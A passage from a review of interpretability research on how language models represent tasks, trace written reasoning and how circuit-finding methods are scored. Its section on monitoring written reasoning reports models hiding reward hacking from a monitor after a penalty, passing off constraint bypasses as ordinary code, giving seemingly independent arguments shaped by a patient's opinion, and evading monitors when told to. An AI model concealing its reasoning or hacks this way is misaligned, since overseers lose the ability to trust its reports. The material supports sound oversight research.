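Yang, Cho and Inoue found a larger role for induction heads in models of up to 34 billion parameters. They measured how far each head's output points towards the task's possible answers (recognition), and how far it favours the correct answer over the others (learning). The top tenth of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20 per cent for recognition but only about the top 50 per cent for learning. Most of their tasks were classification, where the same few labels recur throughout the prompt, so copying them helps. In the antonym task every answer is new, which may explain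 some of the difference. Repeating Yin and Steinhardt's method on the classification tasks, by removing induction heads while keeping function-vector heads, would show whether it does.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used sparse autoencoders to break task vectors into features. They worked mainly on the small model Gemma 1 2B and searched for the fewest features that could replace a task's vector without losing its effect. In the circuits they found, task-detection features are active where an example ends, such as on "cold" in "hot → cold". Task-execution features are active on the arrow, just before the answer. In ordinary text, the execution feature for antonyms is active on the "and" of "hot and cold", before the second word appears. Ablating a task's detection features weakened its execution features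 in nearly all the tasks, so the two are causally linked.

These circuits are large. With about 500 nodes, they reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, where 1 would match the full model, and the search covered only layers 10 to 17 of 18. They also start from completed examples. About 97 per cent of the detection features' activation fell on the answers in the examples and none on the opening line, "Follow the pattern:". That line doesn't name a task, so the lack of activation there is weak evidence about how the features respond to real instructions. But a zero-shot prompt contains no completed answers, so either the same features also respond to a word like "opposite", or something else must activate the execution features.

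### Instructions compared with examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from instructions. They had a larger model write instructions for about 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each. Instead of shuffled examples, they used three baselines: strings of tokens sampled from the model, passages of real text, and instructions for other tasks. The first two contain no request, so comparing against them partly picks out heads that respond to being given any task. Instructions for other tasks still contain a request, but its content is different. The three baselines led to broadly similar sets of heads, and the researchers averaged over the baselines.

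In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither examples nor instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. But the vectors for instructions and those for examples came largely from different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, seven were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from a thousand heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is greater than chance, but it seems too small for a single mechanism.

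Davidson and colleagues then took the activations from one kind of prompt at the heads they had chosen with the other. Example activations from heads chosen with instructions mostly worked better than instruction activations from heads chosen with examples. The instruction heads seem to play a minor part when the model has examples, while the example heads seem less useful when it has an instruction. Each instruction head also had a smaller effect, so the processing is probably spread across more heads. Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain comes from adding a larger vector.

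Instruction vectors worked better in models after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. In OLMo 2, an open model with published intermediate versions, instruction vectors improved after training on sample responses and again after training on people's preferences between responses. Example vectors already worked well in the base model.

Davidson and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to monitor which task a model has picked up.

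Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found nearly the opposite. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and looked for words that describe the task. On antonym prompts, some heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave "opposite" and "reverse" rather than the antonym itself. On average, 73 per cent of these "lexical task heads" were the same whether the prompt used an instruction or examples. The Jacobian lens finds similar words that describe the task in the residual stream as a whole.

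Yang, Li and colleagues tested whether the heads also do the same thing when the prompt gives instructions as when it gives examples. They averaged the heads' activations over prompts of one style, scaled them up, and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency when the target was its capital, did not help.

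How strongly these heads activate also helps explain why wording matters so much. Accuracy on the same antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that failed tended to activate the heads more weakly, and strengthening the heads' activity repaired some of the failures. Ambiguous examples can also mislead the model. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea could be either the maker or the country of the Hwasong-6 missile. On prompts like this, the heads for naming a product's country were more active and the heads for naming its maker were less active.

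A check would have to examine an attention head's output, because the head's location alone reveals little about the task. One head in layer 16 produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a manufacturer. In a test on code, strengthening the heads that produced "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90 per cent of the time. Strengthening them too much made the model repeat the word instead.

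The two overlap figures, 73 per cent and at most seven heads in 20, measure different things. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, separately for each kind of prompt, whereas Yang, Li and colleagues chose them by the words in their output. Yang, Li and colleagues used the same list of words for both kinds of prompt, which favours heads that behave alike in both. They also set a low threshold, requiring only one matching word among a head's top ten on a tenth of the prompts. They accept that their heads are only part of the mechanism, and that the logit lens would miss a task representation that doesn't resemble words. A model may well therefore use a shared label for the task but separate routes for extracting it from instructions and from examples.

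Different methods of choosing heads can also give very different lists for the same task and prompt style. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), two methods agreed on only two of ten heads for antonyms in Gemma 2 2B, yet neither method's heads were consistently better at steering the model across the tasks tested. The methods agreed more closely in GPT-J. Davidson and colleagues used one scoring method throughout but had to use different controls for instructions and examples, and some of the gap they found could come from this difference in controls.

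### Triggering a task and locating it

Most of this evidence comes from putting something into a model, such as a vector, and watching its behaviour change. A vector that triggers a task may not recreate the state in which the model normally does the task, and its source may not be where the task is done. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether the vector recreates that natural state. If it does, copying in the model's own activation from a prompt with correct examples should also work, and the vector should keep working when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between correct and shuffled examples.

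In the table, a score of 0 means no gain over shuffled examples, and a score of 1 means the same gain as copying in the natural activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change at one layer, at the last token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the natural activation | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
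| Add the function vector at its usual size | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At their usual size, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same size did slightly better than the right vector (0.61 to 0.67), so the strength of the push may matter as much in that model as the task the vector represents. In Llama, no other direction worked nearly as well as the right vector.

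The researchers tested one task in each model, at one position, and picked settings where the vector worked well. The natural state may be spread over several layers or positions, so copying a single activation could fail even if that activation was part of it. Function vectors may still be useful for steering, but the result means that a successful vector is poor evidence about where the model keeps the task.

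Shih and colleagues also provide better evidence. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Then they altered the internal representation of one written state and left the text alone. In 80 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state to compute with and not just an answer. A function vector for one version of the task also produced the target answer in 64 per cent of cases, but at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the directions that held the state, so the two edits had produced broadly similar results through different activations.

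A fixed vector is also a crude imitation because it makes the same change whatever the input. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) replaces it with an input-dependent change to each head, which is closer to how a head normally behaves.

Even a vector that matched the natural state would locate only the signal for "antonym". The model must still retrieve the answer, "slow". Yang, Li and colleagues identify a candidate for this second step, which they call retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer. When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer. Ablating the task heads might therefore stop the model from giving antonyms without affecting its knowledge of them.

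### A closer control for instructions

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 the same adjective with two different instructions, one asking for its antonym and the other for its comparative form ("slow" and "faster" for "fast"). Changing the task while keeping the query fixed is about as close as an experiment with instructions can get to shuffling examples.

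In one experiment, researchers copied the activation at the last token of the instruction into a prompt with only a filler token before the query. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking, so the model had stored something about the instruction before it read the query. Copying activations at two layers together usually helped more than the sum of their separate effects. This may partly explain why Davidson and colleagues, who tested heads one at a time, found the individual instruction heads so weak.

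Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention paths through the 1-billion-parameter models. For different instructions, these paths ran through largely the same heads in the earliest layers and different heads in later ones. They conclude that the stored instruction selects a circuit for the query. They did not intervene on the models in this part of the study, so it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the patching.

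Their design could settle the dispute over shared heads if researchers swapped activations between the two instructions instead of adding them to a prompt with no instruction. They would run the model on "fast" under both instructions, then copy all the lexical task heads' outputs at once, without rescaling them, from the antonym run into the comparative run. If this changes the answer from "faster" to "slow", and the same heads have this effect when worked examples set the two tasks, the model uses a common representation. If the swap works only with Davidson and colleagues' separate sets of heads, it probably doesn't. Ablating each set under the original instruction would then show which heads are necessary. The few-shot deduction heads that Nguyen and colleagues found need the same test.

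Even setting up the swap would be difficult with a coding agent. Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose short instructions that end before the query begins, and they note that real instructions are often mixed with the material they apply to. An instruction like "Speed up the login service" also has no single-word answer to watch for, and two agents could follow it correctly but write quite different code.

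## Studies of reasoning written out over many tokens

Most of the circuits described so far produce a single token, but a coding agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts. Each token is the output of one forward pass and part of the input to the next, so the computation runs partly through the text, and a graph of a single pass shows only part of it. The maths solutions in one set discussed below averaged 4,208 tokens each, and the model ran all 48 of its layers for each token.

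Attention heads can read the activations at earlier positions, but a late layer's result can reach the bottom layer only through a written token. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many solutions. Researchers have therefore looked for attention heads that use what the model has already written, and for sentences that influence the rest of a solution.

### Heads that use the last written result

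In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head in each, to write out running results. One task was to determine parity, which is whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the model should write 1, 1, 0, 1, where a 1 means the number of 1s so far is odd.

Suppose the model has written the first two results and has to produce the third. The latest result, 1, is the token it has just written, so it is already at the last position, but the model still needs the third input. The head in layer 1 finds the marker that ends the input list, and the model uses the distance from that marker to work out which input comes next. The head in layer 2 fetches that input, also 1, and the MLP combines the two into 0. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The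 attention heads here mainly find the input to combine with the latest result, which is already at the last position, whereas Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as reading the model's earlier results.

The model kept its perfect accuracy when the researchers forced both heads to follow exactly this pattern, but accuracy fell to near chance when they blocked either head from reading its target. The attention heads also don't depend on the task. A model trained only to copy its input learned parity perfectly in fewer than 20 rounds of extra training on its second MLP layer alone.

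Other circuits can produce the same steps, however. Some narrow models attended only to every second input and recovered the others from neighbouring positions. A one-layer model also learned to write correct parity steps, although the circuit described above needs two layers. A reader therefore can't tell from correct steps which circuit produced them.

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, that produce written reasoning. Their prompts contained made-up facts, such as "Lempuses are tumpuses" and "Max is a lempus", so that the model could not rely on memorised ones. After some worked examples, the model wrote a chain of statements leading to an answer. Dutta and colleagues divided each chain into ten steps of three kinds: choosing what to write about next, copying a statement, and drawing an inference.

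They expected a separate circuit for each kind of step but found heavy overlap. The heads they had picked out for inference also handled the choosing and copying. The model kept more than 90 per cent of its accuracy with about 400 of its 1,024 heads active and the rest set to average values. That is still about 40 per cent of the heads, so the result narrows the search but doesn't really locate a circuit.

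At most steps, several attention heads wrote the same answer at once, all from about layer 16 of 32 onwards, but they drew it from different places. For inferences, some heads took the answer from the model's own earlier steps, which suggests that the model was using what it had written. For copied statements, they took it from the question. Other heads took the right word from one of the worked examples, where it had played a different role, so they supported the correct answer using irrelevant information. Dutta and colleagues traced these routes by following attention and applying the logit lens, but did not test each route with an intervention.

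A model may also keep track of its progress without relying fully on the text. Pan and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found neurons in later layers that each correspond to one state of a problem. These neurons kept updating correctly even when some written steps were wrong or missing.

### Measuring how much a sentence matters

Dutta and colleagues analysed ten short steps one at a time, which cannot be done by hand for 4,000 tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used sentences as the units of analysis. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model (one trained to write long solutions before it answers). They chose ten hard maths questions that the model answered correctly 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

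To test a sentence, they cut the solution off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original. Then they compared the final answers with those from another 100 continuations that included the original sentence:

importance = KL divergence (answers with a different sentence, answers with the original sentence).

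The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80 per cent of continuations with the original sentence and in 40 per cent without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.38.

Earlier studies had used a quicker test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. Calculations seem to matter most on that test, but with resampling, sentences that make a plan or express doubt about earlier work matter more. This is because a calculation may be inevitable once the model has chosen a plan, so removing the sentence changes little, as the model just does the calculation again.

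In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 has a leading zero when written as four bits. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Expected accuracy, measured by resampling, rose sharply at that sentence. The quicker test missed the rise because it forces the model to answer at sentence 13, before the conversion is done.

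Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads" inside the model, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, usually the same ones across heads. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary example, this linked the decision to recheck "20" (sentence 12) to the later discovery that 19 and 20 conflict (sentence 43) and to the explanation of the mistake (sentence 66). Bogdan and colleagues call this a tentative circuit, with sentences as its parts.

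The three methods agree only loosely. The correlation with the resampling results was 0.22 for attention from receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlation for blocked attention substantial given the noise in resampling, but it is low enough that the methods could often pick out different sentences. Attention from receiver heads also depends on a sentence's position in the solution, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

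Removing a sentence may also fail to remove the idea in it. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, points out that models often restate the idea a few sentences later, much as backup heads take over from an ablated one. It therefore measures a sentence's effect only in continuations where the idea never reappears, and counts how many times a researcher has to remove the idea before it stops reappearing.

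Resampling requires only the ability to restart the model partway through its reasoning, not access to its activations. But testing all 144 sentences of an average solution with 100 continuations each would require generating about 30 million tokens. That is too much computation for every code change, though a reviewer could test a few suspicious sentences. Resampling also measures a sentence's influence without explaining how the model produced the sentence.

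### What reasoning training adds

Most circuit research has used models without this kind of training, so it matters how much the training changes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reasoning models with their base models. The figures here are from the version presented at ICML 2026.

They began by sorting sentences of written reasoning into kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. To do this, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, with only 5 to 15 features in the final versions. With so few features, each has to cover a broad kind of step. The small size also made the features more stable. Across five training runs on one model, 93 per cent of features reappeared, compared with about 30 per cent in earlier research on large autoencoders.

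Next they tried to make each base model reason like its trained counterpart without changing its weights. The base model wrote the solution. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, and the researchers added a vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that this closed. These are the results on a set of 500 maths problems for three reasoning models with the same 32-billion-parameter base:

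| Reasoning model | Training | Base model alone | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Rewards for its own answers | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Imitating another model's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then rewards | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of maths problems, the vectors closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained only with rewards (reinforcement learning) and about 11 per cent for the other five. The researchers had to intervene on only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in the four reward-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning step it could already take, while imitation teaches it new ones.

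Control experiments on two of the reward-trained models support part of this. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the share from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, and random directions of the same size made the base model worse than it was alone. But the base model still relied heavily on the reasoning model, which determined where to intervene and which vector to use. The vectors had also been trained using the reasoning model's predictions. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results for imitation might reflect a failure to find good vectors. They tested only mathematics.

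If they are right, circuits found in a base model have a fair chance of remaining after reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown this directly, since the experiment compared behaviour, not circuits. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied learned by imitation, so its planning and backtracking may work differently from those of a model trained with rewards.

### The case for reading the text

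The written reasoning might make it unnecessary to find circuits. A reviewer can read it without access to the model's weights, and it covers the whole of a long task, whereas an attribution graph covers one token and often fails. Because a model has a limited number of layers, it also has to write out any long enough chain of dependent steps. In the login example, an agent might write that stored results will let revoked users in for a while but that the tests don't check for this.

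Written reasoning can also reveal intent, which actions often can't. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers alone may not show whether it tried and failed or held back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which a second model, acting as a monitor, answers questions about what the first one did, such as whether a hint influenced an answer or whether a coding agent cheated. Monitors are scored on both catching real cases and clearing innocent ones, so one that flags everything does badly. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

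OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-6 Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. If a task is too hard to do without writing out the reasoning, the model apparently has to write it in a form people can read. This is probably the best argument for relying on the text, because the most complicated misbehaviour should then leave the most evidence.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

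### When the text leaves things out

Pan and colleagues list several ways written reasoning can be misleading. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that changing the order of multiple-choice options could change a model's answer, while the model gave a plausible argument without mentioning the order. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found models that wrote a mistake and then continued as if they had written the correct result. Pan and colleagues attribute much of this to parallel computation. If a model reaches an answer by several routes at once, as Llama 2 did for Dutta and colleagues, a single line of argument can describe at most one of them.

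Those models are fairly old, and a newer one might describe its reasoning better. But training can also make the description worse, as Google found by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

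If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the original 100, but only about 80 of the 126. Someone who counted only these mentions would have thought that hacking was declining. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

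Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, yet at most lengths that reasoning was less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty and left out evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, the difference mostly disappeared.

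In one set of tests, Astra answered health questions that came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented what looked like an independent argument for them. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation, at least in its shorter reasoning. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but it could easily mislead a person approving code changes.

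Astra can also do more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by OpenAI, suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. It is much better at controlling its written reasoning, too. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. When told not to think about a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI doesn't know why this control increased, but it grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had even more control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release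 because the test did not yet exist.

The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol overall, and that monitors that saw both actions and reasoning caught far more of the sabotage than those that saw only reasoning. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's reasoning, and the company is looking at methods that read activations.

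Methods for tracing a single pass may be most useful when a model writes almost nothing before a decision, because the computation behind the decision then has to fit into fewer passes and the methods have a better chance of covering it. They may also recover steps that the model didn't write. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bharadwaj (2024) in which a model wrote placeholders instead of its steps, and the logit lens could still recover those steps from the model's deeper layers.

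A long, plausible argument that omits the real influence is harder to deal with. OpenAI knew that the patient's opinion had affected Astra because it had run the same questions with and without that opinion. A reviewer could test a coding agent the same way, for instance by deleting a comment from a file and running the task again several times, but would first have to suspect that comment.

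## Tests of whether a located circuit is the right one

Most of the studies described so far defend a proposed circuit by altering or isolating parts of a model and showing that the output changes, or survives, as predicted. This is good evidence that those parts matter, but a different set of parts might have passed the same test. A reviewer who examines only one circuit may therefore miss whatever the model does through another.

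An explanation of a model's computation consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can find the place first and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm first and then look for its parts in the network. With either approach, they need a way to tell good results from bad ones.

### Scoring circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models and tasks. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in a sum. The four tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, school science questions, and indirect object identification. In the last, which is the best known, the model must complete "When Mary and John went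 to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The prompts are zero-shot, and the language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

Each prompt comes with a fixed partner, usually one that calls for a different answer. To score a circuit, the benchmark runs the second faithfulness test described earlier, with the partner prompt as the corrupted one. The score is

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit),

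where each term is a difference between the logits of the two answers, and the empty circuit is the model with every part replaced. As with the patching score in the Lisbon example, 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model.

A method can usually raise its faithfulness score by including more of the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its weaknesses. If a method's circuits all scored 1.2 because they left out parts that push towards the wrong answer, their performance ratio would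 be 1.2, better than the 1 that a perfect copy of the model would score. Their distance would be 0.2, where 0 is best. The distance is therefore the better measure for people who want to catch a model's mistakes.

Patching every edge separately takes too long in large models, so the most successful methods estimate the effects instead:

estimated effect = change in the activation × slope of the output score.

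One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all edges at once. If the partner prompt would change an activation by 3, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. This is called attribution patching. It goes wrong when the slope changes along the way, so a refined version averages the slopes at several points between the two prompts. These are the circuit-model distances for Llama 3.1 8B:

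| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole components, refined estimate | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Single edges, simple estimate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Single edges, refined estimate | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The refined estimate for single edges did best on average across the benchmark, although the simple one beat it on two tasks. Methods that select whole components did badly because including a component means including all its outgoing edges. Patching each edge exactly did worse than the refined estimate on the names task in a small Qwen model, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.02, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge on its own, which may not predict what happens when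 many edges are removed at once.

The near-perfect scores are weak evidence about small circuits, because circuits with more than a tenth of the edges cover nine-tenths of the range over which the benchmark measures the area. A method whose circuits did nothing until they contained 1 per cent of the edges, and matched the model perfectly from then on, would still have a distance of about 0.01. Nobody could read a circuit with a tenth of Llama's edges, so the smaller circuits that matter most to a human reviewer hardly affect the score.

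The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to do the names task through a circuit they had specified, so the true circuit is known. Here a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, the overall winner 0.71 and exact patching only 0.28. A version of the simple estimate that uses average activations scored 0.78, even though its circuits in GPT-2 were far less faithful than the winner's (a distance of 0.29 against 0.03). A method can therefore be good at finding faithful circuits but only moderately good at recovering the true one. This result comes from one artificial model, but researchers can rarely make this comparison.

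An open competition on the same benchmark later produced better circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

### Looking for one variable

The other approach starts from a proposed algorithm, such as addition with carrying. Adding 17 + 25 produces a carry of 1 and gives 42, while adding 30 + 47 produces a carry of 0. If we use the second sum's carry in the first sum, the algorithm gives 32. A researcher who thinks certain features hold the carry can make the same swap inside the model by patching only those features, then check whether the model also answers 32. The score is the share of swaps for which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

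The methods differ in what they can patch. Distributed alignment search trains a set of directions in the activations to make the swaps succeed. The alternatives choose among existing units, either the features of a sparse autoencoder or individual entries of the activation vector. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer.

| What is patched | Position of the right answer, colour questions | Position of the right answer, easy science questions | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
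|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 91% | 84% | 83% | 65% |
| Chosen single numbers | 73% | 82% | 80% | 58% |
| Chosen autoencoder features | 65% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| The whole activation | 68% | 72% | 62% | 45% |

The trained directions did best, as expected, because only that method builds its units for the variable being tested. The sparse autoencoder's features did no better on this test than the plain numbers they were meant to replace, and usually did worse. Mueller and colleagues call these plain numbers neurons, but most are entries in the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons are good units.

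The part of the benchmark closest to multi-step reasoning is the position of the right answer. In the proposed algorithm, the model first works out which option is correct and then retrieves its letter. The high scores suggest that Llama does keep these two steps separate.

Results for the carried 1 were weak in Llama and no better than chance in Google's Gemma 2. Perhaps neither model carries, which would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that Llama does arithmetic with many small rules. Or the models may represent the carry in a form that these methods can't detect, since all of them look for linear directions. Non-linear methods did substantially better on this track in the later competition. But the more freely a method can reshape the activations, the more easily it can fit an algorithm that the model doesn't use, so a better score alone would not show that the models carry.

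### Different circuits that pass the same test

A circuit can meet the standard formal criteria for faithfulness, completeness (nothing that matters is missing) and minimality (nothing in it is superfluous) without being the right one. Niels and Iván examined these criteria, which come from the original study of the names task, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. They found that a circuit can meet all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. They also found that removing components makes some incomplete circuits complete.

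Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible mechanistic explanations for the behaviour of the same tiny network. This can happen with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 when only the first is true. It could also compute "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 when either is true. Both methods always give the same output, but through different intermediate values. If one set of neurons fits the first method and another set fits the second, faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer either.

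Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed that something similar happens in pretrained language models. They tested an assumption behind most circuit research that each ability sits in one particular set of components. Their method trains a mask over the model's edges to find a small set that does the task when every other edge is set to zero. It then searches again with a penalty for reusing any edge from the first set.

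On the names task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4 per cent of the model's edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges in either circuit. On eight other tasks, including several grammar tests and one on completing code documentation, pairs of circuits got at least 91 per cent of answers right and overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

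Other methods were unstable too. One popular algorithm, which removes edges one at a time, found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it visited a layer's attention heads. Attribution patching found different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

Part of their explanation is that if a model's answer is roughly a sum of small contributions from thousands of edges, many different selections of edges will reach nearly the same total. With contributions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6 but share no numbers. The totals don't have to match exactly either, because the model only has to rank Mary above John. As a model grows, the number of possible selections grows enormously, which makes such coincidences unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, several faithful circuits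 with little overlap exist.

Their results are still compatible with a shared core. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would have about 46 in common, so the 96 shared edges are roughly double what chance would give, even with a penalty for overlap. In 20 searches for the names task, 11 edges appeared every time, which would practically never happen by chance. Those 11 alone got more than 90 per cent of answers right. Chen and colleagues reduced them to a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, and that chain alone got 86.7 per cent right.

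The researchers argue that even these three edges are not essential. The full GPT-2 model kept at least 99.8 per cent accuracy when any one of them was removed, but removing any two cut its accuracy to about 31 per cent. When the researchers split the prompts by whether Mary or John came first, they found good circuits for each half that used none of the three edges. But no search that excluded all three produced a good circuit for the whole task.

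The strictness of the test also matters. When Chen and colleagues used another method to find circuits that only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 per cent. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent. The researchers suspect that the stricter goal merely forces the method to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. It may also rule out circuits that get the right answer in a way the full model doesn't. A circuit that can do the task with the rest of the model disabled isn't necessarily one the intact model relies on.

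Chen and colleagues regard each circuit that researchers find as meaningful and causally relevant, but as only one of many ways the model can do the task. A check that monitors only one circuit will therefore probably give false reassurance at times, because the model can do the task by another route while that circuit is inactive.

### Why nobody can search through all the circuits

If many circuits pass, a researcher might want to list them all, or at least find the smallest. A network of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ subsets, which is too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better search method could succeed. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are also a component of transformers, and treated each neuron as a separate unit.

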